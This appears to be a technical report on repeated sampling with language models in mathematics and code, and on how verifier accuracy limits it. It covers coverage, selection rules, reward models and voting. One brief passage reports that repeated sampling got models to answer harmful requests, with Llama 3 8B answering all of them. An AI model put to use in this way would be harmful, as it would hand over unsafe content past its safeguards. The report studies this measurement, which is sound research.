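# Verifier accuracy as the limit on repeated sampling in mathematics and code

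## How a system samples many answers and selects one

Repeated sampling is a way to get more correct answers from a language model without retraining it. A system gives the model the same problem many times, collects the answers and returns one of them. The model is called the generator, and each complete answer is a candidate. A candidate can be a worked solution to a word problem, a program, a formal proof or the whole run of an agent that edits a code repository. The number of candidates per problem is N (papers also write k or K). A second procedure, the verifier, accepts, rejects or scores the candidates, and a selection rule uses the verifier's output to choose the answer that the user sees.

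*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version for school mathematics. The system sampled 100 solutions to each test problem, scored each one with a second model, and returned the solution with the highest score. This method is attractive because the number of samples is easy to raise. A generator that usually fails on a problem may still succeed once in fifty attempts, and the attempts can run in parallel. But that success is useful only if the system can tell it from the failures.

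### Sampling

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score u for every token in its vocabulary. The system converts these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random from them. A setting called the temperature, T, controls the conversion. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives the probability of a token as exp(u/T) divided by the sum of exp(u/T) over the whole vocabulary. If there were only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 0.88 at T = 0.5, 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1 and every run produces the same text, so repeated sampling needs a positive temperature.

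The best temperature T depends on the number of samples N. Cobbe and colleagues used T = 0 when they drew one solution and T = 0.7 when they drew 100. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for one program and 0.8 for 100. When only one of 100 attempts has to work, variety matters more than the reliability of each attempt. A paper may therefore report its one-sample and many-sample results at different temperatures, in which case the two results come from slightly different generators.

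### Verifiers

An outcome reward model is a language model that estimates the probability that a whole solution is correct. To make theirs, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on the training problems, used it to draw 100 solutions to each problem, and labelled every solution by its final answer alone. They then trained the verifier on those labels. Labelling is easy because nobody has to read the solutions, but a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is also labelled "correct".

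A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked human annotators to mark the first step that contained a major mistake. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. Such a model outputs one probability per step, and these must be combined into a score for the whole solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied them, so three steps with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.34.

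A model judge is a general language model prompted to grade candidates, so it needs no special training. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) use the same model as generator and judge, and distinguish grading each candidate in its own call from grading several in one call. The judge's grades are also samples and vary from call to call, so a system can grade each of N candidates M times and average the grades, which takes M × N calls if it grades them one at a time.

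The remaining two verifiers, unit tests and proof checkers, are ordinary software. Unit tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so they accept a faulty program if none of those inputs trigger its faults. A proof checker, such as the one built into the language Lean, confirms that every inference in a formal proof follows. It is sound, meaning that it never accepts an incorrect proof of the formal statement it checks, though that statement may not capture the original question. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call a proof checker an oracle verifier. They class unit tests and model judges as imperfect verifiers because these sometimes accept wrong candidates.

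### Selection rules

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest verifier score. Majority voting ignores scores and returns the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same final answer more often than incorrect ones do. Majority voting works only where a program can tell whether two answers are the same. For code, where two correct programs may have almost no lines in common, *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a substitute that runs all the candidates on the same inputs and measures how far their outputs agree. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* that the winner of a majority vote needs only more votes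 than any other answer, not more than half, so a correct answer can lose outright or can tie for first place and lose the tie-break.

Score-weighted voting combines majority voting with verifier scores. Uesato and colleagues added up the scores of all candidates that shared a final answer and returned the answer with the largest total.

The last rule accepts the first candidate that reaches a score threshold or passes the tests. The system can then stop sampling early, but it may also find no acceptable candidate and return nothing, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) counts as a failure. The paper's analysis also uses the fact that, when candidates are drawn independently, taking the first accepted one is equivalent to picking at random among all the accepted ones.

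Here are four invented problems with five candidates each. The number in brackets is the verifier's score.

| Problem | Correct answer | Candidates in the order drawn | Majority vote | Best-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 15 (0.4), 12 (0.9), 12 (0.7), 9 (0.2), 12 (0.6) | 12, right | 12, right |
| B | 7 | 7 (0.4), 8 (0.8), 7 (0.6), 3 (0.1), 7 (0.5) | 7, right | 8, wrong |
| C | 30 | 25 (0.6), 25 (0.3), 30 (0.8), 40 (0.2), 25 (0.5) | 25, wrong | 30, right |
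| D | 4 | 6 (0.3), 5 (0.4), 6 (0.2), 4 (0.9), 1 (0.1) | 6, wrong | 4, right |

Voting returns two correct answers and best-of-5 returns three. Voting fails on C and D because the correct answer appears only once in each. Best-of-5 fails on B because a wrong candidate has the highest score, even though three other candidates are correct. Score-weighted voting also gets three right, but it fails on C instead of B. On B, the correct 7s have the larger combined weight (1.5 against 0.8), while on C the three wrong 25s together outweigh the single correct 30 (1.4 against 0.8). Accepting the first candidate that scores at least 0.5 gets A and D right and B and C wrong, using nine draws instead of twenty.

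### Measures

Single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that one sampled candidate is correct. In the table, eight of the twenty candidates are correct, so pass@1 is 40%. Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of the N candidates is correct. All four problems have a correct candidate, so coverage is 100%. Selection accuracy is the share of problems for which the returned candidate is correct. It is 50% for voting and 75% for best-of-5. The selection gap is coverage minus selection accuracy at the same N, so it is 50 percentage points for voting and 25 for best-of-5.

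Coverage at a small N can be estimated from a larger pool of candidates. If a problem has n candidates of which c are correct, the chance that a random subset of k contains no correct one is C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Chen, Tworek and colleagues subtract this chance from 1 and average over problems. In the toy example, pass@2 is 90% for A and B and 40% for C and D, or 65% overall. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 60%, which is biased because it treats the draws as if the same candidate could come up twice.

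Coverage is the score a system would get if it always picked a correct candidate when there was one. Computing it requires an answer key, which a system in use doesn't have. No rule that returns one of the N candidates can score higher, though a method that writes a new answer after reading the candidates could. On mathematics benchmarks the key usually contains only final answers, so a lucky guess counts as a correct candidate.

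Some papers compute selection accuracy over fewer problems. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) leaves out every problem whose candidates are all correct or all wrong, since no selector can change the result on those problems. If a fifth problem with five wrong candidates were added to the table, best-of-5 accuracy would fall to 60% over all problems but stay at 75% by the narrower count. The narrower figure measures how well the selector chooses, but not how often the whole system is right.

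For a verifier that accepts or rejects, the relevant measures describe its errors. Let the scorer in the example accept every candidate with a score of at least 0.5:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong candidates | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The true-positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, here 7 of 8, or 87.5%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, here 3 of 12, or 25%. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 7 of 10, or 70%. A stricter threshold of 0.7 raises precision to 80% (4 of 5) and lowers the false-positive rate to 8%, but the verifier then rejects half of the correct candidates.

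Precision also depends on the generator. If the true- and false-positive rates stay as they are in the table but only one candidate in twenty is correct, precision drops from 70% to about 16%, because false acceptances then far outnumber true ones. Precision varies between problems for the same reason. At the 0.5 threshold, all accepted candidates are correct on A and D, two in three on B, and one in three on C. A system that picks at random among accepted candidates would therefore be right 75% of the time on average, not 70%, because each problem counts once, however many of its candidates the verifier accepts. These per-problem precisions matter most when N is large, because they set the precision ceiling, the selection accuracy that an imperfect verifier approaches as N grows without limit.

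Two of these terms have other uses. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses "precision" for the ability to pick correct samples out of a collection, which is called selection here. In learning theory, "coverage" is roughly how much probability the generator gives to the responses that a better model would produce, so it describes a probability distribution rather than a set of samples. In software testing, "coverage" means how much of a program's behaviour a test suite exercises, and Stroebl and colleagues use it that way when they discuss weak tests.

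### Benchmarks

Seven sets of problems recur in the experiments.

- GSM8K contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues published it together with their verifier.
- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5; MATH-500 is a subset of 500.
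- HumanEval, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues, asks for 164 short Python functions and checks each with an average of 7.7 unit tests.
- CodeContests consists of competitive programming problems with hidden test cases.
- SWE-bench takes real issues from GitHub, a site for hosting code, and asks for a change to the repository that passes its tests. Lite and Verified are smaller subsets.
- LiveCodeBench is a growing collection of programming-contest problems with release dates, so that testers can choose problems newer than a model's training data.
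- HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament for high-school students. The February 2026 set in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) has 33 problems with a single final answer each.

The strongest current models score close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated. *Vibe Coding* (2026) puts HumanEval scores at about 95% by 2024–2025, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives 96–97% for the best models on SWE-bench Verified. A selector can add almost nothing when the generator is right 97% of the time on its first attempt, so informative experiments on selection need weaker generators or harder problems. Buvanesh and colleagues, for example, tested two small open models on HMMT and on recent LiveCodeBench problems.

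### The claim

A system returns a wrong answer either because no candidate was correct or because the selection rule passed over one that was. The two shares add up exactly:

1 − selection accuracy = (1 − coverage) + selection gap

This report examines the claim that, once the number of samples N is large enough, a system's wrong answers come mainly from selecting the wrong candidate rather than from having no correct candidate to select. Brown and colleagues argued this in 2024 for majority voting and reward models on mathematics problems. Buvanesh and colleagues made a similar argument in November 2026 for models that grade their own answers.

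Iyengar expresses the same split as a product: the probability that a correct candidate exists, times the probability that the system selects a correct one given that one exists. Further sampling never lowers the first factor, but it can raise or lower the second, since a new draw may be correct or may be a wrong candidate that scores higher than all earlier ones. If a checker accepts every correct proof and no wrong one, the second factor is 1 for any number of samples, and verifier accuracy does not limit repeated sampling. For verifiers that make errors, whether accuracy is the limit depends on how often they accept wrong candidates and on whether selection errors become the main cause of failure at ten samples or at ten million.

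## Coverage: why the chance of a correct sample keeps rising

Suppose that one candidate solves a given problem with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent candidates all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the generator solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the chance that at least one sample is correct is 1% for one sample, 10% for 10, 63% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000. For a success rate of p per sample, about 0.7/p samples give an even chance of at least one success and about 3/p give a 95% chance, so a problem with a tenth of the success rate needs ten times the samples. The chance never falls as the number of samples grows, because a new sample cannot undo an earlier success. Coverage is the average of this chance over all the problems in a set, and how fast it rises depends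 on how p varies from problem to problem.

### Estimating coverage from a finite pool

Nobody knows p in advance, so experimenters estimate coverage from a pool of candidates. Putting the pool's share of correct candidates into the formula in place of p underestimates coverage on average. For example, if p = 0.5, the true chance that at least one of two candidates is correct is 75%. A pool of two candidates contains zero, one or two correct ones with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% for these pools, and the average weighted by those probabilities is 62.5%.

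The estimator of Chen, Tworek and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100% in the same cases, and these average to the correct 75%. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes it as an average of coverage over all k-candidate subsets of the pool. The average is unbiased because each subset is a fair draw of k candidates.

### The experiments of 2024

Brown and colleagues measured coverage at much larger N than was usual at the time. They drew 10,000 candidates per problem from the open models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on four tasks: 128 problems from GSM8K, 128 from MATH, the CodeContests problems, and 130 from MiniF2F, a set of competition problems written as formal statements for Lean. On a fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, they made 250 attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. They also ran smaller models on MATH and CodeContests.

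| Generator | Benchmark | Coverage at the smaller N | Coverage at the larger N |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (N = 1) | 56% (N = 250) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (N = 100) | 98.44% (N = 10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (N = 1) | 57% (N = 10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (N = 1) | 7.1% (N = 10,000) |

The best published system at the time solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in a single attempt. On all five tasks, the weaker models with many samples outperformed a single sample from GPT-4o, which was then a leading model. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

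The Gemma-2B result shows how rare correct samples can be. CodeContests has 140 test problems in this data, so 7.1% coverage is ten problems, and a single-sample accuracy of 0.02% means a few hundred correct programs among 1.4 million. Repeated sampling did not help the Pythia family, since none of its eight models solved a CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues attribute this to a lack of code in the models' training data.

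For most models and tasks, the coverage c at k samples roughly followed the curve

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. With a = −2 and b = −0.3, for example, ten times as many samples halve the logarithm of coverage, and coverage goes from 14% at one sample to 37% at 10, 61% at 100, 78% at 1,000 and 88% at 10,000. Over the middle of that range each tenfold increase adds a similar number of points, hence the common description of coverage as "log-linear". The fit is loose in places, and worst for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F. Models of one family had curves of about the same shape, shifted sideways, so a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of the stronger one's samples to reach the same coverage.

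### Exponential for each problem, a power law on average

For a single problem, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But the fitted curve implies that, once k is large, the share of unsolved problems falls only as k^b, a power law, which is far slower. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They found that in Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models on MATH, the chance of failure does fall exponentially on each individual problem. The power law appears only in the average across problems, and it comes from the small share of problems with a very small p.

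An invented set of 160 problems illustrates this. Half of them (80) have p = 0.5, 40 have p = 0.05, 20 have p = 0.005, 10 have p = 0.0005 and the other 10 have p = 0.00005. The average p is 26.3%. The table compares this set with one where every problem has p = 26.3%. The last column gives real figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. The first two are from Iyengar and the other two are from Brown and colleagues.

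| N | Coverage, equal difficulty | Coverage, mixed difficulty | Unsolved, mixed difficulty | Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 74% | 27% |
| 10 | 95% | 61% | 39% | 61% |
| 100 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 82.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 90% | 10% | – |
| 10,000 | 100% | 96% | 4% | 98.44% |

Ten samples are enough to solve the easiest group, 100 to solve nearly all of the second, and 1,000 to solve nearly all of the third. Each group's failure rate falls exponentially, but harder groups remain. Since each group (up to the last) is half the size of the one before and ten times as hard, the unsolved share roughly halves with every tenfold increase in N, which is a power law with an exponent of about −0.3.

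The general argument replaces the groups with a continuous distribution. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems is about C·p^(β−1), with β positive. A problem survives k attempts unsolved with probability (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−kp) when p is small. Averaging over problems gives an unsolved share of

∫ C·p^(β−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(β)·k^(−β)

where Γ(β), the gamma function, is a constant once β is fixed. For small unsolved shares, −log(coverage) is almost equal to the unsolved share, so this is Brown and colleagues' curve with b = −β. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if coverage follows such a power law, the density of p must have this form near zero.

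Their account also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception when researchers repeatedly tried to get language models to answer harmful requests. The success rate followed a power law for most models but rose faster for Llama 3 8B. That model answered every request within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the rise in its average success rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues used the same idea for forecasting. They fitted a distribution to the observed values of p and used it to calculate coverage at larger k. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this needed 100 to 10,000 times less sampling than fitting the curve directly. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that the data alone cannot support such a forecast. With n samples per problem, the success counts fix only n moments of the distribution of p (its mean, the mean of its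 square and so on), however many problems there are. Distributions that share those moments can still give different coverage beyond n samples, so the forecast also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. This is mathematically correct, but the errors have been modest in practice. Iyengar used 32 samples per problem to forecast coverage on MATH and CodeContests at up to 8,192 samples. The average error was 3.3 percentage points with a fitted distribution and 2.6 with a plain power law.

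### Attempts that fail together

Calculating coverage from average accuracy can greatly overestimate it, as it does for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If every MATH problem were equally hard, the model's average accuracy of 27% would give 96% coverage at ten tries. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With 10,000 samples, however, coverage reaches 98.44%, or 126 of the 128 problems, so the model solves at least 42 of those 44 at least once.

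*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that when problems vary in difficulty, coverage is always lower than the equal-difficulty formula predicts, and calls the shortfall a "correlation tax". Candidates for a given problem are independent, but if its difficulty is unknown, each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. In the mixed set above, the first attempt succeeds 26% of the time. After one failure, the next attempt succeeds 19% of the time, and after ten failures, only 2%.

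Using a second model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B across the MATH problems. Splitting the samples between the two added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures were unrelated. The overlap is similar among software agents. All 175 submitted systems that Iyengar examined failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. At least some of those 26 can be solved, though, since the best recent models reportedly solve 96–97% of the issues, which leaves at most 20 unsolved.

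### Coverage in 2026

Drawing several samples instead of one still raises coverage substantially on problems that are hard for the model. In *Funnel of Thoughts*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) drew 32 candidates per problem from six open reasoning models. On the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, coverage rose from 60.7% with one sample to 83.1% with 32. On two easier sets, coverage had little room to rise, going from 93.8% to 99.1%.

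*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) gives a fuller coverage curve for a weaker generator, a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 90 AIME problems. Coverage was 8.4% at one sample, 18.3% at four and 44.4% at 256. From four samples on, each doubling added between 3.6 and 5.2 percentage points, with no sign of levelling off. If the model had had the same 8.4% chance of solving every problem on each sample, coverage would have reached practically 100% by 256 samples.

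The best evidence for frontier models comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal, such as debugging software or configuring a system. Buvanesh and colleagues report that going from one attempt to five adds 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists single-attempt scores of 58.2% for Astra and 57.9% for Fable. Adding the gains to these scores gives coverage at five attempts of about 71% for Astra and 79% for Fable, or 47 and 52 of the 66 tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, both models would have coverage near 99% at five attempts.

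So two models with the same single-attempt score can differ greatly in how much a verifier could recover. On the tasks that it solved at least once, Astra succeeded in about 82% of its attempts and Fable in about 73%. Astra's failures were concentrated in tasks that it failed every time, where no selection rule could have helped, while more of Fable's were on tasks that it solved in other attempts. The difference is only five tasks, and another five runs might well change it. Still, 79% is a high figure for this benchmark. In late November 2026, almost three months after Fable 5.1 came out, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page was 67.2%, for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

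Training can also push single-sample accuracy and coverage in opposite directions. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate a stronger model's word choices on the small models' own answers. In one case, pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose by 7.8 points while coverage at 1,024 samples fell by 16.7 points, or five of the 30 problems. This can happen because a small change in a problem's success rate p changes its coverage at N samples by N(1 − p)^(N−1) times as much. This factor is 1 for every problem at N = 1, but at N = 1,024 it is 368 for a problem with p = 0.001 and practically zero for one with p = 0.1. Large-N coverage therefore depends almost entirely on problems the model rarely solves, and a slight loss on those can outweigh large gains on the rest.

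This reversal does not always occur. On coding problems, the same kind of training raised coverage at every N that Ge and colleagues tested. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an intermediate case in which reinforcement learning on mathematics raised pass@1 from 19.7% to 31.6% but added only 12 newly solved questions out of 377. Most of the gain came from more reliably solving questions the model could already solve. Such training partly substitutes for a verifier, because it makes a single sample more likely to contain a correct answer that the model could already produce.

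### Lucky answers and problems out of reach

Most answer keys in mathematics hold only final answers, so lucky guesses can inflate coverage. AIME answers are whole numbers from 000 to 999, as Artificial Analysis notes, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the correct answer for about 64% of problems. Before training, the small models that Ge and colleagues studied had coverage between 73% and 88% at 1,024 samples, averaged over three AIME papers and one other competition. Those figures are worryingly close to the guessing rate. But models do not spread their answers evenly over the thousand numbers, and one that keeps repeating a few wrong answers gains much less from luck.

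Bad reasoning can reach the right answer in other ways too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then states the correct x = 73 in the next line. A wrong analysis of a game can also happen to give the right count over the range of numbers in the question. Such accidents matter more when N is large. If a model never finds a valid solution but hits the right number by accident once in a thousand attempts, the problem will almost certainly count as solved after 10,000 samples. A sound proof checker rules this out for formal proofs, while unit tests only reduce the risk.

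Some problems, at the other extreme, have no successes at all. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* draws 2,048 samples for each problem of the 2026 AIME, and zero successes in that many samples are still compatible with a p of up to about 0.15%. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability would reach full coverage with unlimited samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* instead allows for a group of problems with p = 0, which sets a ceiling on coverage. Both can be right, because many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling each token, and that can remove every correct solution. The distinction rarely matters in practice, because a success rate of one in a billion is as useless as zero when only 10,000 samples are drawn.

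Someone has to read the solutions to find out how much of measured coverage is luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems, three per problem, all with final answers that matched the key. The reasoning was valid in 96 and invalid in 6. The other 3 were for one problem whose key was wrong, so the smaller Llama model got credit for a wrong answer. The larger one never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem on which it never matched the key.

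Correct answers reached by luck were slightly more common on harder problems. On problems the model got right more than 75% of the time, all 30 solutions had valid reasoning. This fell to 27 of 30 on problems it got right between 10% and 25% of the time, and below 10% it was 11 of the 12 solutions with a correct answer key. Those 12 solutions come from four grade-school arithmetic problems, so they are weak evidence about an AIME answer that turns up once in a thousand samples. On GSM8K, at least, most of the coverage is real, because the rare correct candidates usually contain sound reasoning that a good enough verifier could recognise.

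## Votes and outcome reward models: where selection levels off or falls

The GSM8K verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 greatly improved accuracy with up to 400 candidates per problem, but accuracy began to fall beyond that.

### A verifier trained for grade-school mathematics

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the generator, a GPT-3 model, on the 7,500 training problems for only two epochs (passes through the data). They then trained the verifier for one epoch on about 750,000 labelled solutions, 100 from the generator for each problem.

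The generator's training was stopped early to keep its solutions varied. With more epochs, its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but its coverage at 100 samples peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The model had become overconfident, and its samples included fewer ways of solving a problem.

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier estimates, after every token, the chance that the solution will be correct. This is harder than making one estimate at the end, because the verifier has to predict how an unfinished solution will turn out. A version that made one estimate per solution learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the per-token version performed better in the end. They suspect that the extra predictions lead the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers.

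With 100 candidates per problem, a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters that answered once. Selection therefore improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size, but it brought no benefit when the training set was small. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This suggests, as the paper notes, that the verifier often relied on coarse cues rather than checking each solution thoroughly.

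Coarse cues may be enough to rank 100 candidates but not several thousand. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall after 400 candidates to the growing risk of finding "adversarial" solutions, which are wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. If the generator wrote such a solution once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of finding at least one would be about 10% among 100 candidates and 96% among 3,200. Best-of-N returns that solution if it has the highest score, even when hundreds of other candidates are correct.

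Letting several of the top-ranked candidates vote on the final answer partly solves this problem. With 100 candidates, voting among the top 3 to 5 worked best, and with 3,200, voting among roughly the top 30 did. A single high-scoring mistake then gets only one vote, while the votes of correct solutions go to the same answer. Voting fails if the high-scoring mistakes share a final answer, or if the top group contains only one correct candidate.

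Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, use a more gradual version of this vote. Their method draws many random subsets from the pool, picks the highest-scoring candidate in each, and returns the most common answer among these winners. With 100 candidates and subsets of 10, the top-ranked candidate wins 10% of the subsets, the second 9% and the tenth 4%, so the method is in effect a vote weighted by rank. It can be reliable even when best-of-10 favors the correct answer only weakly. If best-of-10 would pick the correct answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 30% of the time, the vote over many subsets will usually be right.

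### Three selection rules on MATH

Brown and colleagues tested selection on much larger pools, applying majority voting, best-of-N and score-weighted voting to their 10,000 candidates per problem, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, but the largest improvement for any of the three selection rules was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra 9,900 samples per problem produced a correct candidate for 20 more of the 128 problems, while the selection rule that improved most got about one more problem right.

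Splitting the wrong answers of that best-improving rule by cause gives these shares of all problems:

| Samples | Wrong answers | No correct candidate | Correct candidate not selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.5% | 17.1% | 42.4% |
| 10,000 | 58.6% | 1.6% | 57.0% |

Selection errors accounted for 71% of the failures at 100 samples and 97% at 10,000, but the total number of failures hardly changed. Almost every problem that gained a correct candidate still failed because the selection method chose a wrong one.

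All three rules improved on a single sample, which is right 27% of the time, then levelled off at around 100 samples rather than declining as the GSM8K verifier did. The result is strong evidence about voting and ArmoRM, but weaker evidence about outcome verifiers in general. ArmoRM is a general preference model, built to predict which responses people would rate highly and not trained specifically to check mathematics. The GSM8K verifier was trained on labelled solutions to problems of the same kind as the test problems. Some of the correct answers to the 20 newly covered problems may also have been reached by luck, through faulty reasoning that a verifier should reject.

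### Why majority voting levels off

Majority voting has a limit that more samples cannot overcome. Suppose a generator gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the other 30% scattered over many different wrong answers.

| Samples | Chance of at least one correct candidate | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
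| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Among 100 candidates, the common wrong answer gets 40 votes on average and the correct one 30. The standard deviation of this 10-vote lead is 8.3, so the correct answer still wins occasionally. Among 1,000 candidates, the average lead is 100 and the standard deviation only 26. Because the lead grows in proportion to N and the standard deviation only with its square root, the wrong answer wins almost every vote when N is large. Voting over ten samples gives a small gain because the scattered wrong answers, which make up 30% of samples, rarely win a vote of ten.

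*When More Sampling Hurts* proves that as N grows, voting accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the generator's most common answer is correct, and that accuracy on all other problems goes to zero, even where coverage goes to 100%. Rare correct answers therefore add to coverage without helping the vote, which is how Brown and colleagues explain the plateau in their voting results.

The height of the plateau depends on the generator and the problems. On GSM8K, *When More Sampling Hurts* reports a plateau of 87% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97% for the 70B model, with coverage of 100% for both. On MATH-500, the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 88% coverage with 256 samples, but its voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems that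 it usually got wrong, where the wrong answers were scattered enough for the correct one to get the most votes.

Adding a verifier to the vote can change which answer wins in the long run. In the example above, a filter that accepts 80% of the correct candidates and 50% of those with the common wrong answer leaves 24% and 20% of all candidates, respectively, so the correct answer wins. If the filter accepts 65% of those wrong candidates, 26% remain and the wrong answer still wins. The correct answer wins only if its acceptance rate is more than 4/3 that of the common wrong answer. Score-weighted voting has the same limit, with average scores in place of acceptance rates. A verifier that only weakly separates correct solutions from wrong ones will therefore fix close votes, but not those where the wrong answer is far ahead.

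### How average accuracy can rise and then fall

More votes help on some problems and hurt on others, so average accuracy can rise or fall. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, analyse a simple case in which every problem has two possible answers. The generator is right more than half the time on easy problems and less than half the time on hard ones. In the following invented set, 60% of the problems are easy and the generator answers each correctly with probability 0.8, while 40% are hard and the probability is 0.45.

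| Votes | Accuracy on easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 45% | 66% |
| 11 | 99% | 37% | 74% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

With 101 votes, the system is back to the accuracy of a single sample. The reason is that the gains come sooner than the losses. If a problem has a success probability p, going from 2m − 1 votes to 2m + 1 changes its accuracy by

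C(2m − 1, m) · [p(1 − p)]^m · (2p − 1)

Adding votes raises accuracy when p is above one half and lowers it when p is below. These changes shrink faster as m grows when p(1 − p) is smaller, and it is 0.16 for the easy problems and about 0.25 for the hard ones. After a few votes, the easy problems therefore have little left to gain, while the hard ones keep losing accuracy slowly.

Let a be the share of easy problems, and p₁ and p₂ the success probabilities on easy and hard ones. The best number of votes is then approximately

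2 · log[a(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − a)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

which comes to 10 in the example, where the best odd number is in fact 11. Average accuracy rises and then falls if two conditions hold. The easy problems must be further from one half than the hard ones, and there must be enough easy problems for the first extra votes to help on balance. The theorem in the paper has the second condition the wrong way round. By that version, accuracy in the example would never fall.

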